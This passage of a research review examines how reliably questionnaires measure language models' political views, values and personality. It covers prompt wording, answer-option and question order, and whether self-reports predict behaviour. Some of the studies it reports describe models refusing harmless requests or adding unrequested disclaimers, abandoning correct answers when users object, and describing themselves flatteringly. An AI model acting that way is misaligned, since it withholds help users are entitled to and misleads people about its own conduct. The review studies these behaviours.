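In 2024, rewording a question could move a model far along a political scale even when its general leaning stayed the same. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. They wrote ten versions of the question that introduces each statement, with changes as small as "view" for "opinion", and gave them to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models that most reliably picked an option.

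GPT-3.5 and Mistral both scored as left-wing and libertarian with all ten versions of the prompt, but each model's two most distant positions were further apart than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's on the same test in 2020. GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Röttger and colleagues consider models far less stable than people. That is plausible for these two models, although no people answered the ten versions.

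Many of these changes don't reverse the answer. *The Generation Gap* (2024) asked 249 World Values Survey questions with eight different prompts and got inconsistent answers to 56.3% of the questions. But for 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on the same option or one next to it. That standard is easy to meet on short scales, because an inner option on a four-point scale and its two neighbours make up three of the four possible answers.

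Wording differences that people would barely notice can change a model's answers. In Johnson's tests of Google models from 2022, some answer distributions changed when a prompt wrote "God" with a lowercase "g" or switched between "organisation" and "organization". An early model called LaMDA gave different answers about family depending on whether the question contained "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Johnson therefore averaged each World Values Survey item over 6 to 20 paraphrases, such as "How much does family matter in your life?"

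Averaging a model's answers over paraphrases gives a steadier result than a single answer, but it can hide how much the answers vary. A model that calls religion very important in half of the versions and unimportant in the other half gets the same score as one that gives a moderate answer every time. Johnson argues that each answer comes from the interaction between a prompt and a model, so the variation isn't noise around a fixed inner opinion. If that is right, the average also depends on which paraphrases the researcher happened to write, and a report should give the spread along with the average.

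### Forced choice and free text

Models of that period often didn't choose an option unless the prompt required one. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the 62 statements with the four answer options but no instruction to pick one. Three of the four GPT models and a smaller model, Zephyr, never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave valid answers for 76% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In nearly all of them, the model said it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides. Only six were refusals to answer.

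Yet 10 of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had used prompts meant to force a choice. Whether models complied also depended on how the prompt was worded. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to pick an option, but mostly stopped when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. GPT-4 rarely gave a valid answer under any of the prompts.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each statement. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed when it had to choose an option and mostly disagreed when it wrote freely. Neither model shifted the other way on any statement. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so one of the formats must have biased the answers. Multiple choice may have encouraged agreement, or the request for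 an opinionated text may have encouraged disagreement, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Free-text answers were not fully stable either. Changing the type of text reversed GPT-3.5's position on 13 statements and Mistral's on 10. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend making claims about particular settings, such as how a model writes opinion pieces, rather than about a model's values in general.

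Switching between closed formats can have a similar effect. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* reports that rewriting questions in yes-or-no form significantly changed the answers across tasks, models and languages. People can also answer "Is the weather good?" differently from "Is the weather good or bad?", so survey designers try to avoid yes-or-no questions.

Other researchers have found closer agreement between formats. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found answers to be relatively consistent between multiple choice and free text, according to the summary in *GYROval*. This can be reconciled with the reversals, because the two models that Röttger and colleagues tested stayed on the same side for about two-thirds of the statements, which could fairly be called relative consistency. That may be enough for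 describing a model's general leaning, but not for reporting its position on a specific issue such as abortion.

### Option order on World Values Survey questions

Rupprecht and colleagues ran a more systematic test with 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They gave nine models each question in its original form and with ten kinds of change, and repeated every prompt 25 times, for 167,400 answers in all. The changes included typing errors, synonyms, paraphrases, reversed options, and a closing plea not to refuse, with a claim that the research was very important.

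The table gives the share of questions for which a model's answer distribution stayed exactly the same.

| Model | Options reversed | "Don't know" removed | Middle option added or removed | Plea not to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 76% | 55% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 73% | 60% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 81% | 53% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 39% | 27% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 11% | 3% | 11% |

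Within the Llama family, the largest model was by far the most stable. But Mistral 7B was about as stable as models many times its size, so size is only part of the explanation. Even the largest models remained sensitive to paraphrasing, both alone and combined with reversed options.

An exact match is a strict test, and it counts random variation as sensitivity to the prompt. A model that answered a two-option question by tossing a coin would give the same split in two sets of 25 answers only about 11% of the time, even with an unchanged prompt. The smallest models answered more randomly when given the same prompt repeatedly, so their very low figures don't show how much the changes affected their answers.

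The effect of option order is clearer because its direction was consistent. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5% to more than 2,000%, though an increase that large can reflect a very small starting number. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a larger version of the study, in which almost all of the 18 models showed the same preference. People tend to favour early options when they read a questionnaire and late options when an interviewer reads it to them, so here the models resembled listeners.

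This can be true alongside the preference for the label "A" that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, because a model can favour both a letter and a position, and the favourites vary between models. *GYROval* describes tests by Zheng and colleagues on 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over four letters. LLaMA-30B picked A most often (34.6%), while GPT-3.5 picked C most often (32.3%). A correction that works for one model may therefore make another's answers worse.

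The safer remedy is to ask every question several times, so that each option appears once in every position. With four options this takes four prompts, while testing every possible order would take 24. Telling the model that the options are in random order does not remove the bias. The software that Kreutner and colleagues describe also lets researchers switch between label schemes such as A/B/C, 1/2/3 and i/ii/iii.

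Another approach is to do without labels. Shen and colleagues, whose work *GYROval* summarises, compared ways of obtaining answers to the World Values Survey from ten models. Every method gave volatile answers with a substantial bias towards particular options. The most robust was perplexity, which measures how improbable the full text of an option is as a continuation of the prompt. For an option made up of the tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$,

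$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid \text{prompt},w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

and the option with the lowest value counts as the answer. Earlier work had favoured free text. Perplexity removes the pull of the letters, but not a model's preference for certain phrases, which Johnson had to correct for in PaLM.

### The order of the questions

People's answers can depend heavily on the previous question. In a September 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when they were asked about him first, and 57% did when they were asked about Al Gore first. Gore's figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second, so the gap between the two men was 18 points when each was asked about first and 3 points when each was asked about second.

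Kang uses a regularity in such data to compare people with models. Let $M_{AB}$ be the probability that a respondent gives different answers to two yes-or-no questions when question A comes first, and $M_{BA}$ the same probability when B comes first. The difference is

$$q=M_{AB}-M_{BA}$$

In the Clinton–Gore poll, 22.1% of respondents answered the two questions differently in one order and 22.5% did in the other, so $q$ is almost zero even though the ratings moved by 7 and 8 points. Earlier researchers found values near zero across 72 data sets. This can occur when the same share of people repeat their first answer in either order.

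Kang tested a small open model, Qwen3 4B, on 18 pairs of questions. For each pair, the program asked one question, recorded the probability of each answer, then put each answer into the conversation in turn and asked the other question. In 13 of the 18 pairs, changing the order moved the probability of "yes" (or the corresponding option) by more than 20 percentage points for at least one question. For 13 pairs, $q$ was outside the narrow range around zero that Kang had set in advance.

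These shifts are larger than those in the Gallup poll, but the model was also nearly certain of many of its answers. For 17 of the pairs, it gave one answer a probability above 99% in most of Kang's measurements. A poll result can move by several points when a question about Clinton makes a few people reconsider Gore. A single model that is nearly certain of every answer can only keep its answer or switch completely, so its order effects will tend to be either very small or very large.

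Swapping which option was labelled A and which B changed the verdict on $q$ for 4 of the 13 pairs with lettered options. In one pair, $q$ was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other. The average, +0.18, would have looked like a moderate departure from human behaviour, although neither value was moderate. Kang concludes that researchers should check whether a model's probabilities are spread out at all before treating them as a survey distribution.

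Results from one model with four billion parameters can't establish how common this is. Longer questionnaires give some sign of it. An earlier study, reviewed by Röttger and colleagues, gave GPT-3.5 the Political Compass Test in 100 random orders and got substantially different results. Asking every question in a new conversation removes the problem, but no human respondent answers a questionnaire that way.

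### What a stable ranking protects

Defenders of these measurements can accept most of this evidence and still argue that the general pattern holds, since a test with a constant error can show which of two models scores higher. GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed left-wing and libertarian through all ten paraphrases. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar argument from a study by David Rozado, who found that models lean in the same political direction on different tests.

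The most detailed support comes from *GYROval* (September 2026). It uses 224 short scenarios based on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the scenarios, and three experts screened them. Each scenario offers two reasonable courses of action, and a model's score is the share of its choices on the secular side or on the emancipative side, which favours personal freedom over obedience. Twenty models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered in four roles, which were advising someone, acting as someone's agent, choosing on a person's behalf, and judging someone else's behaviour.

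The level of the scores depended strongly on the role. On average, models chose the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time as agents and 80% when judging others, a difference of 22% of the scale. Scores for different themes, such as family and science, differed by up to 21%. These changes reflect more than format, since a person may well be more tolerant of others' choices than bold when choosing for them.

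The ranking of the models was more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between conditions and, in brackets, the highest value that perfectly stable models would typically reach. This maximum is below 1 for roles and themes because each one has its own scenarios.

| Change | Obedient to emancipative | Sacred to secular |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |
| Theme | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
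| Sampling temperature (11 models) | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |

All these rankings agree more than expected by chance, but mostly at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. In the middle, T-Lite moved from 19th to 4th place on one axis, and gpt-oss-120b moved from 4th to 18th on the other. A correlation of 0.35 is also rather low for a ranking the researchers call preserved.

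A simple equation shows what such stability can support. Suppose that model $j$ gets the score

$$s_{jc}=\theta_j+b_j+\delta_c+\eta_{jc}$$

in condition $c$. Here $\theta_j$ is the model's leaning, $b_j$ is a response bias that it has in every condition, $\delta_c$ is a shift that affects all models equally, and $\eta_{jc}$ is the model's own reaction to the condition. If $\eta_{jc}$ is small, the ranking stays the same however large $\delta_c$ is. A researcher can then say that one model is more emancipative than another, or that a new version has moved relative to its competitors.

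The shared shift still matters when models are compared with something outside their group. Suppose two models score 0.70 and 0.60 on emancipative values as judges but 0.48 and 0.38 as agents, and a country's people score 0.55. The models rank the same in both roles, but both score above the country as judges and below it as agents. A stable ranking therefore isn't enough to show which nation a model resembles, where it belongs on a map of countries, or whether it supports or opposes a policy.

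It also doesn't show what the ranking measures. The bias $b_j$ is the same in every condition, so it makes the ranking more stable. Models that differed only in bias would keep exactly the same order. This matters for *GYROval*, which always presented its options in the same order. The secular or emancipative choice was the second option in 129 of the 141 scenarios that its researchers could classify automatically. A model that tends to choose the second option would score high in every role and on every theme. The researchers report that a pilot test found no substantial effect of order, but the details of that test are lost.

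They also did not paraphrase the scenarios, and rankings can depend on wording. They cite Mizrahi and colleagues, who found that on 15 of 25 other benchmark tasks, at least one pair of paraphrased prompts produced negatively correlated rankings of the models. In a different study, the overall ranking barely changed across 100 prompt templates for a test of general knowledge. Presenting the two options in both orders for the 224 value scenarios would double the number of prompts and show how much of the ranking comes from a preference for the second option. The researchers plan to do this for some of the models.

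## Whether answers predict what a model does

A ranking of models that stayed the same however the questions were worded would still be of little use if high-ranked and low-ranked models behaved the same. The four views of questionnaire scores differ most clearly on whether scores predict behaviour. If a score measures personality, a model that scores high on caution should be more cautious with users. If it mostly reflects the answer format, there is no reason to expect it to predict behaviour, because an ordinary conversation has no rating scale. If it repeats a trained self-description, it will predict behaviour only where training shaped both the description and the behaviour. Those who think answers show whose values a model shares make no claim about traits, but their concern about influence on users assumes that the same opinions appear in ordinary replies.

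### How well self-reports predict what people do

People's self-reports predict their behaviour only in part. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, note that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. At 0.20, the trait accounts for about 4% of the differences between people in that behaviour. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis in which self-reported self-control correlated at only 0.10 with laboratory tasks. People judge their own abilities a little better, with an average correlation of 0.29 between self-ratings and measured performance, according to a synthesis cited in *People have modest, not good, insight into their face recognition ability*.

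Questionnaires and behavioural tasks disagree partly because of the tasks' limits, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the questionnaire is wrong. A laboratory task records what someone does in a single session, and *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* explains that many tasks were designed to affect everyone in the same way, which leaves few differences between people to predict. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that questionnaires predicted related outcomes better than a behavioural task among students at low-income French schools.

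Questionnaires predict behaviour better when researchers average it over many occasions or ask about the exact behaviour. *How Stable, Really?* describes studies by Fleeson and Gallagher in which trait scores generally predicted people's average behaviour, although each person's behaviour varied widely from moment to moment. The participants rated their own behaviour, so the studies partly compared self-reports with each other. A meta-analysis cited by Kocielnik and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.47 between intending to do a particular thing and doing it. A questionnaire for models would therefore be about as good as one for people if it correlated at 0.1 to 0.3 with behaviour on a single task.

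### Items about what assistants do

When a Big Five score fails to predict what a model does, either the model's self-report is uninformative or the Big Five are the wrong qualities to ask about. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (June 2026), Juan Manuel Contreras tried to separate these explanations. He wrote 300 items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily with users or adding unrequested disclaimers. If self-reports on these items still failed to predict behaviour, the use of human traits could not be the reason.

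The 25 models came from 17 developers and answered every item 30 times, each in a new conversation. Factor analysis kept 100 of the 240 direct statements and grouped them into five reliable factors, which appeared in both halves of the runs.

Contreras then wrote 20 ordinary user requests that gave models a chance to show these qualities but did not require them to. Each model replied to each request five times, for a total of 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three AI models each rated every reply except those from their own provider's models.

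| Factor | What a high score describes | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Correlation of human ratings with AI judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, structures answers | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
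| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 | |

People and AI judges mostly agreed about how the models differed, so there were real differences for the self-reports to predict. Guardedness is the most informative trait because people rated it most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it far more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

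Random error in the ratings makes every correlation smaller. The self-reports hardly changed from run to run, so one can correct for the error by dividing by the square root of the ratings' reliability:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}\approx\frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of ratings}}}$$

For guardedness this gives −0.14/√0.62, or about −0.18, so noisy ratings don't explain the failure. For verbosity it gives about 0.71, which would be a strong relationship. But with only 25 models, the uncorrected figure of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. It may reflect length less than it reflects the unrequested extras that readers notice.

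On responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human raters'. A developer who had checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have concluded that this scale worked. The difference between the two correlations is only just statistically significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

### Low scores for sexism and racism

A company could deploy a biased model because a questionnaire found no bias, whereas a questionnaire that fails to predict verbosity or boldness does little harm. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on sexism, racism and morality, and paired each test with a task users might give a model.

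To test for sexism, the researchers had models rate statements such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men" and write reference letters for men and women, then counted the stereotypically gendered words in the letters. To test for racism, they had models recommend neighbourhoods to users who differed only in whether they said they were white or Black. To test morality, they had models give advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld values such as fairness or respect for authority.

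The tests were fairly reliable under small changes. When the researchers rephrased the items, most models' answers were about as consistent as those of 150 Americans who took both versions. Replacing the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark usually left at least three-quarters of the answers unchanged. Reversing the answer options had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

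Scores on different tests were related roughly as they are in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But the correlations between scores and behaviour were at best weakly positive. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models with lower scores tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its letters for women contained many words about warmth and kindness, which can hurt a candidate for a leadership job. Within a family of models, larger ones tended to score lower on racism but show more racial bias in their housing advice.

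Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. This would fit the view that answers repeat a trained self-description. However, they used only one task for each subject, and praising a woman's warmth differs from believing that women want to control men. Reversals also occur in people. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* found that higher scores on a self-report scale with an alpha of 0.86 predicted worse performance on the ability it was supposed to measure.

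### Scenarios built from the items themselves

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) derived its tasks from questionnaire items, which makes it harder for a defender of questionnaires to argue that the tasks did not measure the trait. The researchers took 155 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and turned them into statements about giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that upset people should do so. A model then wrote 16 dilemmas for each statement, each with one option that followed the statement and one that went against it. The researchers kept a dilemma only if three people agreed that it was a real one and that its options matched the statement.

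The 25 models rated the statements and gave advice on the dilemmas in their own words. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared the ratings with the advice only on dilemmas where fewer than 70% of people agreed, because a model that tends to favor impulsive choices may still advise caution when caution is obviously right. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

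That contrast is weaker evidence against the self-reports than it seems, because a rating of 3 out of 7 and a 55% share of impulsive advice are not on a common scale, and the dilemmas may simply have made the impulsive option attractive. The ranking of the models is better evidence because it doesn't require a common scale, and the self-reports also often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive, empathetic or assertive advice. This makes it unlikely that poorly matched tasks explain all the earlier failures.

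### What a single model puts first

A questionnaire could fail to rank models correctly but still show which values matter most to a particular model. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight open models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*. They used 104 real questions from chatbot users and people seeking advice, each with five prewritten replies. In an earlier study, people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking and taken a values test and a personality test. A reply was tagged with agreeableness, for example, if its ratings correlated with people's agreeableness scores.

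Song and colleagues did not have the models write replies. They calculated how likely each model was to produce the ready-made ones, and averaged the logarithms over the set $R_c$ of replies tagged with trait or value $c$:

$$\text{score}(c)=\frac{1}{|R_c|}\sum_{r\in R_c}\ln P(r\mid\text{question}_r)$$

They then ranked the traits and values within each model and compared the rankings.

| Comparison | Ten values | Big Five traits |
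|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Reply probabilities and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Reply probabilities and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

A ranking of five traits is crude, and the figures for single models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. The trait or value an item measured explained about half of the variation in a model's answers on the long questionnaires, but no more of the variation in the reply probabilities than would be expected by chance.

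The researchers think this is because models can easily tell what a questionnaire item measures, as tests of their knowledge of such items also showed. But the models almost never recognised the trait behind a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. The apparent order in the questionnaire answers may therefore come from the models recognising what each item is about.

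However, the reply scores are noisy. Longer replies are usually less probable regardless of content, and the formula doesn't adjust for length. The formula also doesn't separate replies preferred by people high on a trait from those preferred by people low on it. If the scores were calculated exactly as the formula is written, both problems would hide some of the consistency in the models' behaviour. The study is good evidence that the two methods disagree, but weaker evidence that the models have no consistent tendencies.

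### When the same model answers differently

Pengrui Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether traits and behavior are related in language models as they are in people. For example, people with more self-control tend to take fewer risks. (A different Han led the study of how well models know psychological tests.) Twelve instruction-tuned models took the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire. They also played a card game that measures risk-taking, associated words with social groups, stated their confidence in factual answers, and responded to moral dilemmas before and after a user disagreed with them.

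About 24% of the relationships between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and only 52% of those were in the direction found in people, about the share expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, with 68% matching the human direction for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model, the only model clearly above chance.

The study's main analysis tested whether a model gave in to users more often under the conditions where it also rated itself as more agreeable. Each model answered under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repetition, and the researchers analysed each model separately. This removes the model's usual level of agreeableness from the calculation, as in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, so a model with a perfectly stable trait would have no variation to analyse. The main analysis therefore did not test whether agreeable models are more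 likely than others to give in, although the study is often read as showing that they are not.

Kocielnik and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, responded to some of these problems in 2026. They gave 11 models questions about the exact task, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in this game. The models did the task either in the same conversation, where they could see their earlier answers, or in a new one. The table shows the average correlations within models.

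| Self-report and task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to honesty, and well-judged confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Intention, and giving in to other people's opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Intention, and risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Intention to be unbiased, and unbiased word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the relationship between answers to specific questions and behavior averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, close to the human figure for intentions. The most predictive Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on those tasks. Specific questions can therefore predict behavior that broad traits do not, but for most of the models the relationship disappeared in a new conversation. It stayed clearly positive overall only for Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B.

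When tested on giving in to others, models described their intentions similarly in both conditions, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. Having the questionnaire in the conversation had changed what they did. People may also feel bound by an intention they have just declared, but a developer needs to know how a model will behave with users who never gave it a questionnaire.

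### Small samples and noisy measurements

The studies that compare models are very small by the standards of personality research. *Prospective Memory, Personality, and Individual Differences* calculates that researchers need 194 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and 782 people for one of 0.10. Contreras had 25 models, and Jung and colleagues could use only 16 in their behavioural comparisons. With 16, a correlation has to be around 0.5 to be statistically significant. Models from the same developer also share training data and methods, so the number of independent respondents is even smaller.

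A result near zero for one trait therefore can't show that questionnaires predict behaviour less well in models than in people. Contreras's average over five factors is more precise, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. That rules out a moderate average relationship, but the top of the interval is close to how well broad traits predict behaviour in people. The evidence against replacing behavioural tests with a questionnaire is much stronger than the evidence for a large difference between models and people.

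In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine behavioural evaluations and 12 model configurations, including newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They asked each model to predict its own behaviour rather than answer personality items. For example, a model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many academic subjects. They also dealt with noise more directly, by estimating the highest correlation that measurement error would allow and leaving out cases where a model's behaviour was too noisy or too constant to predict.

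The models' predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. When they were asked about capable AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.16. Showing the models the exact test questions raised these correlations to 0.24 and 0.28 respectively. The predictions thus contained some information about how AI assistants behave, but almost none specific to the model making them. Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general mainly made the answers more flattering, lowering the predicted rate of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points.

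In people, questions about a specific behaviour predict it better than broad traits do, so it would be surprising if IPIP-NEO items such as "Love large parties" predicted a model's behaviour when a direct question failed to. It is still conceivable, since Blandfort and Pawar asked for forecasts and did not use an established test.

### Why a persona can change both the score and the text

The shaping experiment seems to contradict all this, because the persona instructions that raised a model's extraversion score also made its status updates sound more extraverted. A simple model shows how both findings can be true. Let $P$ be the level of extraversion in the instruction, and let model $j$ have the questionnaire score $S$ and write text with extraversion $T$:

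$$S=s_j+aP+\varepsilon,\qquad T=t_j+bP+\eta$$

Here $s_j$ and $t_j$ are the model's default levels, $a$ and $b$ are the effects of the instruction, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are noise. When a researcher varies $P$ for one model, $S$ and $T$ rise together if $a$ and $b$ are both positive. When models have no persona, $P$ is the same for all of them, and the scores predict the text only if models with a high $s_j$ also tend to have a high $t_j$, a relationship the shaping experiment doesn't test.

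Suppose two models both become chatty when told to be "extremely talkative" and terse when told to be "extremely silent", and their scores change to match. Without an instruction, the first model might score 4 but be terse, while the second scores 2 but is chatty. Their default scores would then rank them in the wrong order, even though shaping works for both.

The effect on behaviour, $b$, can also be close to zero. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but they did not reliably give in to users more often. In Song and colleagues' study, personas such as an elderly or right-wing person moved questionnaire scores in the same direction as real group differences in 62 of 80 comparisons, but moved reply probabilities in that direction in only 40 of 80, as expected by chance.

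The type of task probably explains much of the difference. A model writing a status update can easily display the character in its prompt, often in similar words, but it has no obvious way to do so in a card game or a disagreement about a moral dilemma. A company that tells its chatbot to be patient can expect patient-sounding replies, but it would have to test separately whether the chatbot still explains things properly when a user asks the same question a fifth time.

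## What persona instructions and prompt language change

A persona instruction can change a model's questionnaire score and the tone of its text without changing how it plays a card game. Survey researchers use such instructions for a different purpose. They tell a model to answer as a Kenyan, or as a woman in her sixties, and hope its answers will match those of real people in that group. They can check the answers against real surveys, so this use of personas is easier to evaluate than claims about a model's own character.

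### Three framings of the same question

A model's answers to questions about values can depend on whether the prompt asks it to play a person, talk to them or describe them to someone else, because such questions have no fixed answer. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with a factual question, whether a 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive, which a model should answer the same way in all three cases.

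| Framing | Sample prompt | What it asks the model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as yourself | The survey question alone | Which option do you choose by default? |
| Answer as a person from a group | "Answer as if you are from Kenya." | What might one such person say? |
| Predict the group's answer | "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" | What do people there tend to say? |

When a prompt does not specify a persona, a model may answer as a human or as an AI. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) asked GPT-4 how important leisure time was in its life. GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining in the second case that an AI needs no leisure. An average of these answers would describe neither a human nor an AI. The study therefore left prompts without a persona out of most of its analyses and told the models to answer from the perspective of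 a human, which is already a weak persona.

When a model is told to adopt a persona, many answers to a question are acceptable. Vietnamese people's ratings of the importance of God range from 1 to 10, so a model playing a Vietnamese person could believably give either extreme. If the model is asked instead to predict how Vietnamese people answer, it can be right or wrong. Accurate predictions show that it knows something about Vietnam, but they aren't evidence of its own values.

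Wedgwood and colleagues also tested a variant in which the user says "I am from Kenya" before asking the plain question. The model still answers for itself, but it may adapt its answer to the user. Whether it should adapt is a matter of opinion.

### Naming a country in 2024

Tao and colleagues, who found GPT-4o close to Finland and far from Jordan on the Inglehart–Welzel map, also tried to move models toward a given country by telling them they were an average human being born and living there. With GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the gap between model and country narrowed for 71% to 81% of countries and territories, depending on the model. For the rest, it stayed the same or widened.

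Some of those failures probably involve countries that GPT-4o was already close to. It started so near Finland that almost any change caused by the word "Finland" could move it further away, while it had a lot of room to improve on Jordan.

### Four prompts, 13 language–country combinations

In July 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues compared the framings by giving GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. The 13 combinations of country and language were Egypt, Jordan and Morocco in Arabic; Great Britain, Kenya and the United States in English; Argentina, Colombia and Mexico in Spanish; Canada in French; India in Hindi; Russia in Russian; and China in Chinese. The 21,008 answers work out to one per question for each model, prompt and combination.

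Each model's answer to the plain English question served as its baseline, $B$. With $R$ for the answer to another prompt and $H$ for the answers of people in the country, the researchers calculated

$$\text{alignment}=d(B,H)-d(R,H)$$

where $d$ is a distance from 0 to 1, for most questions a rescaled Wasserstein distance. A positive result means that the prompt moved the answer towards the country's.

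Suppose that 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a country's people choose options 1, 2, 3 and 4. A baseline answer of 1 is 0.67 away from them and a new answer of 3 is 0.27 away, so the alignment is 0.67 − 0.27 = 0.40. No other single answer is closer than 3. Even a model with perfect information about the country would remain some distance away, because one answer can't match a divided population.

| Model | Local language only | User names own country | Persona | Prediction |
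|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well whenever the prompt named a country. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, prediction worked better than the persona in all 13 combinations. The improvements were modest, with GPT-5.4's average distance from people falling from 0.343 to 0.270 and Claude's from 0.312 to 0.293.

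Gemini's score is also based on fewer questions, because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. Most of its refusals were in Arabic.

Prediction prompts do better partly because of how closeness to a population is measured. On an ordered scale, the single answer closest to a population is the median, and a model given a prediction prompt is roughly being asked for that answer. In the invented country, a person picked at random would be 0.36 away from the population on average, further than a model that always answers 3. A model that correctly follows a persona instruction by answering as a plausible but atypical Jordanian therefore gets a worse score for doing so.

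The prompt wording may also have worked against prediction. Every prompt, including the one asking for a prediction, ended by instructing the model to choose the option that "best matches your view" if it was unsure.

Telling a model where the user came from changed its answers more than switching the prompt language did, even though nothing in the prompt asked it to adapt. The changes often did little to bring the answers closer to those of the user's compatriots. GPT-5.4's answers moved only 0.007 closer, and Qwen's moved slightly further away.

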